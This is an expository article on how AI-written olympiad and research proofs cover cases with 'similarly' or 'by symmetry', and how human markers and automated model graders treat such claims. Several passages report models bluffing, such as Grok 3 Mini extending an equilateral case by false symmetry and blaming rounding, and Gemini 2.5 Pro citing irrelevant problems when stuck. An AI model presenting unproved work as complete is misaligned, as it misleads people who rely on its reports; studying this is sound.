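- "Incomplete proof" is for leaving out an essential component, such as one direction of an equivalence.

Suppose a model proves that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is composite for even n and writes that the odd case is similar. A judge could reasonably label this over-generalisation, a vague argument, an incomplete proof or all three, so adding up the labels could count the same gap up to three times. A proof that never mentions odd n could receive some of the same labels, so the labels don't distinguish a false claim of analogy from an overlooked case.

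Some of the labels also apply to proofs whose cases are sound. Taken literally, "wrong division" would apply to the split into x ≥ y and y ≥ x, which overlap harmlessly at x = y. Guo and colleagues also examined disagreements between the judge and human markers, and found that the judge would mark a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even if it used the theorem correctly.

Guo and colleagues list incomplete proofs, nonexistent premises and single steps that lack rigour among the models' frequent failures. They found that prompting the models to reflect on specific failure modes did not solve the problem.

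### An equilateral triangle standing for every triangle

One published example, from *The Open Proof Corpus*, contains an explicit appeal to symmetry. The corpus consists of 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school olympiads. Six models from the first half of 2025 wrote the proofs: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Mini, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Thirteen human judges, who had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. They marked 43% of the proofs correct.

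The researchers observe that models often overgeneralise from simple cases, citing Grok 3 Mini's attempt at a geometry problem from the olympiad's 2000 shortlist. Each side of an acute triangle has two marked points, the foot of the altitude from the opposite corner and the point where the inscribed circle touches the side. Reflecting each line through two of the feet in the line through the corresponding two touching points gives three new lines. The task is to prove that these lines form a triangle whose corners lie on the inscribed circle.

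Grok 3 Mini first proved the result correctly for an equilateral triangle. There the feet of the altitudes are also the touching points, so each line is its own reflection, and the lines meet at the touching points, which are on the circle. The model then wrote that calculations for specific triangles, such as the one with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 2), confirmed the result, and it attributed the numerical discrepancies to rounding. It concluded that the result holds for every acute triangle "given the symmetry of the configuration".

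The only symmetry available is that the corners can be renamed without changing the problem. Renaming the corners of a triangle with three different sides never makes it equilateral, so it can't extend the worked case to the others. A suitable combination of stretching and shearing turns any triangle into an equilateral one, but it generally changes right angles and turns circles into ellipses. The image of an altitude therefore need not be an altitude, and the image of the inscribed circle need not be a circle. So neither map lets the worked case stand for the rest. The theorem is true for all acute triangles, so the omitted cases are true, but they need their own argument, and supplying it is the whole problem.

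The corpus's labels record only whether a proof is correct, so they can't show how many of the other incorrect proofs fail in this way. Finding out would require reading the judges' written reasons and the proofs themselves. Even that would miss some omissions, because the judges were allowed to pass a proof that lacked an edge case if the case was easy to prove.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also covered gaps by citing a particular geometry problem from the olympiad's 2004 shortlist. It did this in more than 15 solutions, often to problems that had nothing to do with geometry, and always at points where it seemed to be stuck. Across models, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

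A proof can omit a case and still reach the correct final answer. For a set of problems with definite answers, the researchers looked at the proofs behind the correct ones. When they required a valid proof as well as the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by only 8%, but o3's fell by almost 30%. They did not attribute these drops to any one kind of error. Skipping the proof of a true case would have this effect, because the answer would still be right.

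### Looking for missing cases in Euclid

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explicitly checked for missing cases when they compared the style of AI and human proofs in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They had models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* using only Euclid's foundations and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the book three times and produced 1,395 proofs. An AI judge compared each with the proof in Thomas Heath's English translation. Where a proposition needed several cases, the judge had to confirm that the model had argued each one separately or given a general argument that demonstrably covered them.

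The judge flagged 18 proofs for skipping cases that needed their own argument or for another logical defect. A separate audit flagged 11 more for contradictory geometry, such as a point in two incompatible positions. Two of the researchers, both with mathematical training, reviewed all 29 and confirmed defects in 26, or 1.9% of all the proofs.

All three mistaken flags were for a missing case. They involved Propositions 9.9 and 9.10, which are about sequences of the form 1, a, a², a³ and so on. In the wording that the models received, both propositions mention only squares. Under Proposition 9.9, for example, if a is a square, then so are all the later terms. Heath's proof also covers cubes. Because the model's proof did not, the judge concluded that the model had skipped a case, even though it had proved the full statement it was given.

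The comparison could also miss skipped cases, because Euclid sometimes left out cases himself. If a model cited exactly the same results as Heath's text, the procedure classed its proof as a perfect match and did not check it for missing cases. This happened with 64 of the 1,395 proofs. In the theorem about the triangle ABC and the point D, for instance, a model that cited the same results as Euclid could have repeated his omissions undetected.

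Li and colleagues do not break the 26 confirmed errors down by type, but at most 15 of them, or about 1% of all the proofs, were missing cases. That is the number of errors left from the judge's logical review after removing the three mistaken flags, and the review also looked for unsupported assertions, circular citations and invalid inferences. The true number of missing cases could be higher because the judge was instructed to presume a proof valid when in doubt, and the experts reviewed only 18 unflagged proofs.

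The errors affected proofs of 22 propositions, none of which the model got wrong in all three runs. When Li and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a summary of each error and asked for a new proof, it succeeded every time. Errors were more common in propositions with long proofs. Heath's proofs of the affected propositions average 755 words, compared with 314 for the whole book. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each attempted the *Elements* once, and the AI judge found no errors in their 930 proofs, though experts did not review them.

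Opus 4.6's proofs were also longer than Heath's, averaging 568 words, and relied more on definitions and axioms and less on earlier theorems. This fits what the First Proof referees noticed about routine detail. A proof may be long because it spells out steps that nobody would have questioned, so length is poor evidence that a model has worked through every case.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

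Structural errors make up 2.1% of GPT-5.5's failures on AdvancedMathBench, and 1.9% of Opus 4.6's proofs of Euclid contain a confirmed error of any kind. These figures aren't comparable, because the first is a share of failed proofs and the second is a share of all proofs. Structural errors can also become a larger share of failures as a model improves, if its other errors fall faster.

The problems differ just as much. First Proof used only problems that several models had failed to solve in preliminary tests, and Kong and colleagues removed those that models reliably solved. The Open Proof Corpus aimed for problems that models would get right about half the time. Li and colleagues used all of the *Elements*, including many short and easy propositions. Problems also differ in how many cases they need, and a model can't misuse a claim of analogy in a proof with no case split.

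The judges' different standards also affect the figures. An unproved edge case could count as a failure for the strict judge that Guo and colleagues used and still pass in the Open Proof Corpus. Both sets of figures are a poor guide to what current models do, because they describe models that were already more than a year old when GPT-6 Astra worked through Euclid without a detected error.

None of the five studies reports how many proofs contained a case split, how many of those covered some cases with "similarly" or "by symmetry", or how often the omitted cases did follow. The most important missing number is the total count of these claims of analogy, including the correct ones, because without it even a complete list of failures would be hard to interpret. Fifteen wrong claims out of 30 would be reason to check every such claim, but if there were 1,000 in total, a reader could usually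 believe them.

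## How much should an unproved case cost?

In December 2025, markers in London read the scripts from the first round of the British Mathematical Olympiad, which had 1,756 entries. Problem 2 asked for all real numbers x, y and z satisfying

x² + 2yz = 4, y² + 2zx = 4, z² + 2xy = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (x − y)(x + y − 2z) = 0. Many candidates divided by x − y, which dropped the case x = y, then carried on with x + y = 2z and found all four solutions. The dropped case takes one line to rule out, because the third equation minus the second becomes (z − x)² = −3, which is impossible for real numbers. Leaving it out therefore doesn't change the answer. The UK Mathematics Trust's *British Mathematical Olympiad Round 1 2025 Markers' report* (2025) still calls this case a vital part of the question and predicts that many candidates who found every solution will be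 disappointed with their low scores.

*The Open Proof Corpus* is more lenient. Its instructions deduct about one point out of seven for missing an edge case that is easy to settle, and they count a proof as correct if it would earn at least five. A grader that passed one of these British scripts would probably be right by the corpus's standard, but by the markers' standard it would have made a false acceptance, the approval of an invalid proof. Counting a grader's errors on omitted cases therefore requires first deciding how many points an omission should lose, and the existing rules differ on that.

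### Who has to do the work

The corpus's instructions set a much heavier penalty for calling a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious, or for extending a pattern without proving it. Either error makes the whole proof incorrect, which is consistent with the rule that a model can't derive what it skips.

Four experienced judges tried out the instructions on about 300 proofs, and the researchers then revised the instructions to settle ambiguities. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. In most of the disagreements, one judge had missed an error, which rewording the instructions could not have prevented.

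*QED-Nano* includes a grading prompt with nearly the same list, adapted to a score out of seven. Minor mistakes, such as missing an easy edge case, usually lose one or two points. Major ones, such as calling a non-obvious step trivial, lose "a significant number of points" and may invalidate the proof. This prompt, the one that warns about bluffing, was one of five that the team tested, and they trained their model with a different one. That one gives credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it, with "conservative partial credit" for a step that is plausible but under-justified.

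A third prompt from the same set distinguishes critical errors from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be correct but the argument is incomplete. A grader that finds a gap must report it, assume the conclusion is true and keep reading. This is a sensible way to look for further errors, but an omitted case may be the proof's only flaw.

The wording of the prompt affects the scores. The QED-Nano team ran all five prompts on 438 solutions that people had already marked, with OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. The average disagreement with the human scores ranged from 1.21 points for the prompt they chose to 1.57 for the one with the minor and major mistakes. They measured each score relative to the average for its problem, so a prompt that was one point harsher on every proof would have looked no worse. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether a prompt deducts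 the right amount for a gap. *QEDBench* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, also tries to isolate the rubric's effect on automatic grades, using two kinds of rubric written by GPT-5.2 Pro, one of them specific to a course.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses one prompt to find possible errors and another to decide whether each one matters. The first defines a critical gap as a step that the rest of the proof depends on and that a competent reader can't fill in by standard methods. Its list of examples begins with an unjustified "by symmetry", "WLOG" or "similarly" where the reduction is invalid or the proof hasn't established it. The list also includes a missing case, such as one sign or one parity. Under this prompt, the model should lean towards reporting any step that the proof depends on but doesn't justify.

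The second prompt leans the other way and treats a wrong rejection as worse than a missed error. It labels each reported error as not real, minor or substantial, and a single substantial error is enough to reject the proof. For gaps, the label depends on a policy that varies with the source of the problems:

- For problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition, a gap may be minor if a competent reader can readily fill it without changing the method, and if the missing detail isn't itself something the problem asks for.
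- For Hard2Verify, a set of olympiad-level problems, a missing argument is substantial if it is nontrivial and the result needs it, even when the answer is right and the strategy is clear. Routine details are minor.
- For the research problems of First Proof, a gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, unless someone has verified a reason why the route fails. This applies even when the missing lemma is hard. But a required case is substantial if it is entirely absent and the solution makes no meaningful attempt at it.

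The corpus's instructions put the burden of proof on the writer, who loses the benefit of the doubt by skipping a non-obvious step, whereas the research policy puts it on the objector, who has to show that the route fails, not just that it lacks support.

### Two endings for one proof

The earlier proof that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is composite for every integer n > 1 deals with even n in one line. It could then end, "The odd case is similar," or it could end, "For odd n, the sum is a difference of two squares, so it factors." The second ending also skips the calculation, including the check that neither factor is 1, but it states the idea that works.

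The table applies each rule by its wording. No study found so far has run graders on these two proofs.

| Rule | "The odd case is similar" | "A difference of two squares" |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus instructions | Incorrect | Correct if the skipped step is easy, otherwise incorrect |
| Prompt with minor and major mistakes | Major mistake | Minor or major, for the same reason |
| Putnam policy | Substantial | Probably minor |
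| Olympiad policy | Substantial | Depends on whether the factorisation is routine |
| Research policy | Substantial, if the grader tries the route | Minor |

The verdicts on the second ending differ because the rules set different standards for how much a reader should supply. A reader who knows Sophie Germain's identity will find the two squares immediately, while one who doesn't may regard finding them as the whole problem. Graders must decide for themselves what counts as "routine" or "readily" done, so two graders could follow the olympiad policy faithfully and reach opposite verdicts.

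Every rule in the table rejects the first ending, but some require more work from the grader. Under the corpus's instructions, a grader only has to notice that the odd case isn't obviously like the even one. Under the research policy, it may have to try the suggested route and discover that it fails for odd n. A grader that accepts "similar" as a coherent route without testing it has no grounds for rejection. The same policy would reject a proof that never mentioned odd n for leaving out a required case, so a proof can do better by falsely claiming an analogy than by omitting the case.

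The error-finding prompt also doesn't make clear whether the gap is critical. Sophie Germain's identity is a standard trick, so a competent reader could fill the gap by standard methods, and the gap wouldn't be critical by the general definition. But the examples of an invalid "similarly" and a missing parity case suggest that it would be. Under the prompt that assumes a gap's conclusion is true, the grader would report the gap and find nothing else wrong, so the score would depend on the marking scheme.

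A marking scheme can decide in advance whether an unproved case loses points. In one problem from *QED-Nano*, O is a point inside a triangle ABC, and D, E and F are the feet of the perpendiculars from O to BC, CA and AB. The line through A perpendicular to EF meets the line through B perpendicular to FD at P. The scheme gives three points for proving that AO and AP make equal angles with the two sides at A, and one more for extending this to B, "or state 'similarly'". The extra point is fair because swapping A and B also swaps D and E, which turns EF into FD and leaves O and P where they were, so the proof at A becomes a proof at B.

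The same scheme gives no credit for assuming "without loss of generality" that O is a special centre of the triangle. A grader with this scheme doesn't have to work out which of the two claims is sound, but it does have to trust whoever wrote the scheme, in this case another model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Under some grading rules, an omitted case carries no penalty. Hard2Verify's experts labelled each step of 200 model-written solutions, and a solution counted as valid if every step was correct. A solution could therefore omit half of the argument and still count as valid, because the missing steps weren't there to be labelled wrong. When Nie and colleagues rechecked the solutions, they found one that had passed without proving an upper bound whose proof takes up a full page of the official solution. They relabelled it as invalid, along with four others that contained false steps.

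### What human markers take off

Olympiad markers usually decide first whether a candidate has essentially solved the problem. Chen's *Guidance for problem captains* (2025) explains how to write marking schemes for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad. Solved problems earn 5 to 7 points and unsolved ones 0 to 2, while scores of 3 and 4 are rare. Points for separate parts need not add up to the full score. If a problem has two halves, each might be worth 2 points alone and both together 7, which markers call "2 + 2 = 7". British markers work similarly on a scale of 0 to 10. They deduct marks when an essentially complete solution omits cases, but give an incomplete argument at most 4.

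An omitted case therefore loses few points if the markers still regard the problem as solved. The USA Mathematical Talent Search's *Round 1 Grading Rubric* gives 4 points out of 5 to an otherwise correct solution that misses one kind of interval, and at most 4 to a solution that overlooks one of two possible orders for the roots of an equation. Marking notes for the 2012 Nordic Mathematical Contest, on georgmohr.dk, deduct one point out of five from a geometry solution that omits the case where two points coincide, although that case "has to be solved separately".

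Some omissions lose no marks. One of the USEMO marking schemes that Chen reproduces has no deduction for configuration issues, which arise when an argument about angles works for one arrangement of the points but needs adjusting for another. In a different problem, a solution that misses only the case n = 1 still gets full marks.

The deduction is much larger if the omitted case contains the main difficulty. Problem 5 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was to find how many attempts a snail needs to cross a grid with hidden monsters. The official solution has an easier and a harder case. Chen helped mark the problem and recalls in a vEnhance blog post, *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), that the idea for the easier case was worth 1 point out of 7. Most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7. A student who solved the easier case and called the other one similar would presumably have scored 1.

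Chen says special cases usually earn no points unless their ideas lead to the full solution or they make up a substantial fraction of all cases. This can be hard to apply. In the n⁴ + 4ⁿ proof, the even case covers half of all integers but contains almost none of the work. A marker who judges by the share of integers covered might award a point or two, while one who looks for useful ideas would award none.

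The size and difficulty of an unproved case don't fully determine how many points it loses. The case x = y in the British problem is as short as many that lose a single point elsewhere, but the markers considered noticing it the key to the question. Chen also observes that strictness varies greatly between competitions and countries, and that the United States is among those that give the least partial credit.

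Markers do accept claims of analogy, and the UK Mathematics Trust prints one in its solutions. Problem 3 asks for the number of ways to reassemble an 11 × 11 grid from L-shaped pieces and a single square so that the square is in a given cell. The largest piece must go in one of the four corners. One solution contains the full argument for the top-left corner, covers the other three "in an analogous manner" and includes the resulting term for each. A reader can check these terms quickly, because a piece in the top-left corner removes the first row and first column, so the cell's row and column numbers both drop by one. A piece in the top-right corner removes the first row and last column, so only the row number drops.

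Journal referees, who don't give points, can send a paper back for revision, as could First Proof's editors. The referees in Greiffenhagen's study often let plausible steps pass unchecked. Of these written rules, the research policy of Nie and colleagues comes closest to that practice. It tolerates the same kind of brevity, but a grader that reads a proof once can't ask the author to supply the missing argument.

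### The price of strictness and of leniency

Strict rules can reject good work. *QED-Nano* reports a test on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems with definite answers, in which the model repeatedly judged and rewrote its own solutions under instructions to demand rigorous proofs. Its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The team explains that the model often reached correct answers by skipping details or making reasonable simplifications, and that the procedure replaced those solutions with ones that looked more rigorous but were sometimes less accurate. The effect isn't general, since the same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B from 61.5% to 69.8%. A wrong rejection may matter more in research, where valid solutions to hard open problems are rare and discarding one may mean losing a discovery. For this reason, Nie and colleagues limit the share of valid solutions that a grader may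 reject.

The argument against leniency comes from experience with students. Chen, blogging as vEnhance in *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024), imagines two contestants who both see that coordinates could solve a geometry problem. Alice realises that the calculation is too ugly to finish and gives up. Bob fills five pages, gets stuck and writes, "simplifying, we get the desired result". Chen would rather reward Alice. If the setup earned partial credit, coaches would have to train students to start calculations that they couldn't finish. Generous schemes also encourage contestants to collect points from special cases with no intention of solving the problem. The usual reply is that low scores discourage weaker students, but this argument has less force when a language model wrote the proof.

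How much work a strict rule adds for an honest writer depends on the kind of analogy. If the cases are symmetric, a few words such as "swap A and B" make the claim checkable, and a grader can reasonably insist on them. If there is no symmetry and the writer means only that the same argument works again, the justification may be nearly as long as the omitted proof. In Chen's inequality with the a³ and b³ terms, for instance, a reader had to redo each step to see that "Similarly" was fair. Requiring the writer to include those steps removes most of the benefit of writing "similarly", but otherwise the grader has to work out the case or take it on trust.

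## Why do automated graders accept the claim?

Automated graders often accept claims without checking them. In *QEDBench*, seven models and 48 experts graded the same proofs, which five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Counting a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 as a pass, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest with 72.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. These totals understate the graders' errors because wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those that they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers call their strongest grader, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

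Those false acceptances involve every kind of flaw. The closest evidence on claims of analogy comes from *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026), which compared the style of correct proofs and first had to filter out incomplete ones. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B checked whether the final answer was right and whether each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. On a sample of 200 solutions, the filter gave the right verdict 93.5% of the time. Its mistakes included accepting ten solutions that left out an important step. It also rejected a valid proof for not stating the analogy explicitly enough, so the same grader can be both too lenient and too strict about omitted arguments.

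The false acceptances have at least five plausible explanations. Researchers have tested some of them on other tasks, but no study found so far has tested any on claims of analogy.

### No text to find fault with

When a proof about three numbers covers only the case a ≥ b ≥ c, the sentence "the other five cases are analogous" may replace 50 lines of argument. A grader can find a mistake in the written case by checking each line against the ones before it, but to find one in an omitted case, it first has to write out the missing argument.

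Checking a sample of the omitted cases may not be enough. The inequality a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca² is true for a ≥ b ≥ c, but it holds in only two of the five omitted orders. A grader that tries one omitted order at random has a 40% chance of picking one of those two. If it tries two different orders, the chance that the inequality holds in both is still 10%. Swapping a and b reverses the inequality, which shows in one line that the cases are not analogous, but the grader has to think of doing it.

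Where there is no symmetry, the grader may have to solve the hard part of the problem itself. For the proof that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is composite, it would have to find the factorisation for odd n. Ma and colleagues looked at problems on which OpenAI's o3 scored at most 2 out of 7 as a prover. When o3 graded other proofs of these problems without a reference solution or marking scheme, it gave 1.4 points too many on average. This fits the explanation, although hard problems may also lead to more convincing wrong proofs.

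Models also have trouble noticing missing text in general. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked which parts were gone. Models scored 56.9% lower on average than when asked to find inserted text. On proposed code changes, the best score was 40.0%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The suspected cause is that attention, the mechanism a model uses to look up relevant parts of its input, has nothing to look up where text is missing. With a placeholder in each gap, the models recovered much of the loss.

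*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applies this explanation to models that grade AI-written clinical notes. A grader can quote the note when it reports a wrong dose, but has nothing to quote when it reports an omission. A panel that reviewed possible errors in the notes upheld 32.2% of the reported wrong doses, 24.6% of the reported fabrications and 6.1% of the reported omissions. The low figure for omissions could also mean more of those reports were false alarms.

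Unlike these omissions, a claim of analogy shows the grader where the gap is, as the placeholders do. Graders should therefore notice it more easily than a case the proof never mentions, so the studies of missing text probably overstate how hard it is to notice. The grader still has to work out what belongs in the gap, and may do so too generously.

*LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, uses the term gap-filling bias for a grader's tendency to supply missing steps itself. In its example, a model drew a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model graders passed it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. This was harmless because the puzzle contained the rule. A grader that does the same with "the remaining cases are analogous" may be assuming an argument that does not exist.

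In one *QEDBench* problem, automated graders accepted a proof that omitted a case. The task was to prove that every cut in a graph (the set of edges between two groups of vertices) is a disjoint union of minimal cuts. GPT-5 Pro and other models assumed that the graph was finite, although the theorem also covers infinite graphs. The human expert deducted points because the argument used finiteness to show that the construction ends. Nearly all the automated graders gave full marks. One grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, even listed the finite graph as part of the appropriate framework for the proof. Everything the proof said about finite graphs could be correct, and it never claimed that the infinite case was analogous, which might have alerted the graders to that case.

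### Credit for looking complete

A marking scheme lists the steps a grader should look for, so it should expose a missing one. Ma and colleagues tested how well this works on ProofBench, a set of 145 competition problems with 435 solutions by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts scored every solution from 0 to 7. The best automatic grader, ProofGrader, ran o3 five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme and took the median score. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.926 points on average. Many competitions deduct about that much for a small unproved case, so the average can't show whether ProofGrader notices one.

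ProofGrader gave at least some solutions far too much credit, but it was about as likely to err in the other direction: 10.8% of its scores were more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs had missed the expert score by two points or more. They found several kinds of excess credit:

- Some solutions followed the outline of the marking scheme but had a false central claim. In one, o3 wrongly rewrote a condition and concluded that a whole range of pairs (a, b) always satisfied it.
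- ProofGrader read some fatal errors as missing justification. DeepSeek-R1 had claimed that a certain quantity is never negative, and its whole reduction depended on this. There are direct counterexamples, but ProofGrader still gave partial credit.
- Technical language earned credit before anyone had checked that the method applied. Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument about heights without verifying that the paths in it do not cross or that its ordering is consistent.

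Confusing a false claim with an unproved one would be especially serious when a proof claims that its remaining cases are analogous. If one of those cases is false, no added detail can repair it, so a grader that deducts a point for brevity has misjudged the proof.

It is less clear that marking schemes cause the excess credit. On average, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high without a scheme or a reference solution, and its bias was almost zero with both. Ma and colleagues read the 20 solutions whose scores changed most between the two set-ups and found that in 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation concealed a fundamental error. The grader gave one solution to a Putnam problem 7 points without the documents and 1 point with them. So the schemes mostly prevent excess credit for polished presentation, though a solution can sometimes get undeserved credit by matching their outline.

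A badly written scheme can instead lead a grader to accept the claim. Models wrote the schemes for ProofBench, and the experts who reviewed early versions said the most important problem to fix was that many gave partial credit for merely stating a lemma. Under such a scheme, "the other five orders follow by symmetry" could earn the point for covering those orders.

Automatic graders in *QEDBench* gave credit for even less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once restated a theorem, announced that it would prove both directions separately, and stopped mid-sentence without proving either. Human graders gave such fragments zero, but five of the automatic graders gave this one between 0.5 and 0.75 out of 1.

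Stricter instructions made little difference there. The researchers gave the graders a second rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. Average scores fell only from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5.2 Pro's grades correlated with the experts' about equally under both rubrics, at 0.69 with the first and 0.67 with the second. But the experts had used only the first rubric, so the 0.67 correlation doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 Pro applied the second.

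These are all observations of graders' mistakes. Testing whether presentation causes those mistakes would require changing a proof's layout without changing its mathematics.

### Points that should fall together

A marking scheme for an inequality in three variables might give one point for choosing an order, four for the algebra and two for the conclusion. Suppose a solution assumes a ≥ b ≥ c without a valid reason but makes no other mistakes. A grader that marks each item separately might award six of the seven points, because every later line is correct under the assumption. But those lines prove only one of the six cases, so an expert might give one or two points.

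Ospanov and colleagues built this kind of dependence into their benchmark of 48 USAMO 2025 solutions with planted errors. A solution with a gap in a fundamental step typically lost points under several other headings too. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The two human annotators reached 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those documents, the best agreement was 0.53.

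Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed more closely with the experts when they did not have the extra documents. They often invented content instead of following the reference solution. Models also erred in different directions. With the documents and a majority vote over 16 attempts, Kimi-K2.5 graded proofs 2.15 points too high on average and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 1.38 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded them 0.62 points too low.

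Ospanov and colleagues then changed how the models scored proofs. In their method, MABGrader, a model argues for each possible score from 0 to 7 and rates how fair each argument is. It makes more attempts at the scores that look promising. Agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gemini's average excess fell to 0.34 points, while Qwen went from 1.81 points too high to 0.98 too low. Since the models had not changed, some of their earlier errors must have come from the grading procedure. MABGrader can't show whether the faulty step was adding up separate points, and it requires a reference solution and a marking scheme.

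*QEDBench* gives more direct signs of piecemeal checking, reporting that graders treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements". In one algebra problem, a solution had to prove that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged, but it assumed this in the proof. All seven graders missed the circularity. Each statement looked acceptable on its own, and the only error was in how the statements depended on each other.

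Graders can also give too much weight to how one part of a proof depends on another. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader sometimes penalised one flaw twice, by withholding the points for several steps and then deducting more for a major error. DeepSeek-R1's solution to a Putnam problem analysed several cases correctly but ended with a wrong formula, and the double penalty could reduce such solutions to zero. It is therefore still an inference that graders accept false analogies because they mark parts of a proof separately, and separate marking may not always favour the writer when it does happen.

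### A familiar phrase

Mathematicians often write "similarly" and "by symmetry" in correct proofs, and language models learn from human writing. A grader may therefore treat "the remaining cases are analogous" as ordinary mathematical style. This is an inference from how models learn, and no study found so far has measured the effect.

If most claims of analogy are sound, a grader that accepts them all without checking could agree with experts more often than one that investigates each claim. Suppose that 95 of 100 claims are sound. The first grader is right 95 times. If the second catches all five false claims but wrongly rejects a tenth of the sound ones, it is right about 90 times. These numbers are invented, and the true share of sound claims is unknown.

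Some evidence suggests that familiarity alone does not make graders lenient. In *QEDBench*, experts in complex analysis tended to accept implicit steps in standard calculations, but some graders penalised them. On average, DeepSeek-V3 scored these proofs 0.14 lower than the experts did, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to cover every possible configuration, the bias went the other way, with Qwen 2.5 Max scoring 0.30 too high and Llama 4 Maverick 0.36 too high. A general tolerance for conventional shortcuts does not fully explain that leniency.

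### Does a long proof hide the sentence?

A claim of analogy may take up one line in several pages, and a grader that reads the whole proof at once may give that line little attention. This could easily happen in the proofs where First Proof's referees found meticulous routine detail next to a vague crucial step. To test this, researchers would need to compare how graders judge proofs of different lengths with the same flaw, and no such comparison has turned up.

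Experiments by Nie and colleagues offer mixed support. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge solutions to research problems from First Proof, and set the rejection threshold to discard at most 5% of the valid ones. The model rejected 35.6% of the invalid solutions with 16 readings of each, and the same share with 64. If it had missed errors mainly at random, the extra readings should have helped.

The model rejected more invalid solutions when it searched the whole text, then successively smaller pieces, and checked each suspected error separately. Most of the gain came from the first two rounds of splitting. The research solutions were much longer than the Putnam solutions in the same study, so they could be split further. But the searches also used more calls to the model, so the narrower focus may not explain the whole improvement.

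Graders can be lenient with short proofs too. The fragment that introduced two directions without a proof of either was only a few words longer than the theorem it restated.

### Sometimes the label is wrong

Experts also overlook cases, though studies of graders treat expert labels as the truth. Nie and colleagues found an example among the solutions in Hard2Verify. The problem concerns a rectangle R divided into smaller rectangles with sides parallel to those of R. No three of the smaller rectangles share a corner. An ant starts at the bottom-left corner of R. At each move, it chooses a small rectangle with a corner at its current position and walks along one of that rectangle's sides to an adjacent corner. The task is to prove that if the ant reaches the top-right corner of R, it has chosen some rectangle at least twice.

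The first claim in the solution was that every cut runs all the way across R, so that the small rectangles form parallel strips. The argument for this started with a vertical cut that stops at a point P inside R. According to the solution, a rectangle above or below P would also have a corner at P. That rectangle and the rectangles on either side of the cut would then have a common corner, but the problem forbids three rectangles from sharing a corner.

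The argument omits the case where P lies in the middle of a side. Let R be a square with side 2, whose top half is one rectangle and whose bottom half is divided into two unit squares. The vertical cut between the squares ends at the centre of R, which is a corner of both squares but not of the top rectangle, since it lies in the middle of that rectangle's lower side. No three rectangles share a corner, yet the pieces are not parallel strips. The rest of the solution counts moves between strips, so it does not cover this arrangement.

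The original annotators had marked every step of this solution correct. It was one of five solutions, out of 42 labelled valid, that Nie and colleagues relabelled as invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes. Under the old labels, a grader that rejected all five would have appeared to wrongly reject 12% of the valid solutions, when it had found errors that the annotators missed. In studies where graders seem too harsh, some of the rejections counted as mistakes may be correct.

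### Would a stronger grader notice?

Some evidence supports the objection that these weaknesses are specific to particular models and that better ones will overcome them. Among the graders that Ma and colleagues tested without reference solutions or marking schemes, the older GPT-4o scored proofs 2.61 points too high on average, compared with 0.92 for o3. A model that can solve more problems can also reconstruct more omitted cases.

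But the models that write the proofs are improving too. ProofGrader's average error was 0.43 points on proofs by two small models, less than half its error on proofs by stronger ones. About 70% of the small models' proofs deserved zero, which made them easy to grade. A grader that is accurate on today's proofs may become less accurate as errors become rarer and harder to see.

The newest comparison with expert scores found so far is by Ospanov and colleagues, from October 2026. No model in it agreed with the annotators as closely as they agreed with each other, but the four models it studied most closely, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, were no longer the strongest available by then. For newer models there are individual cases but no error rates. Nie and colleagues describe a mistake in an early version of a paper that proved the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had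 been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro missed the mistake, but Nie and colleagues found it with their own two-prompt procedure.

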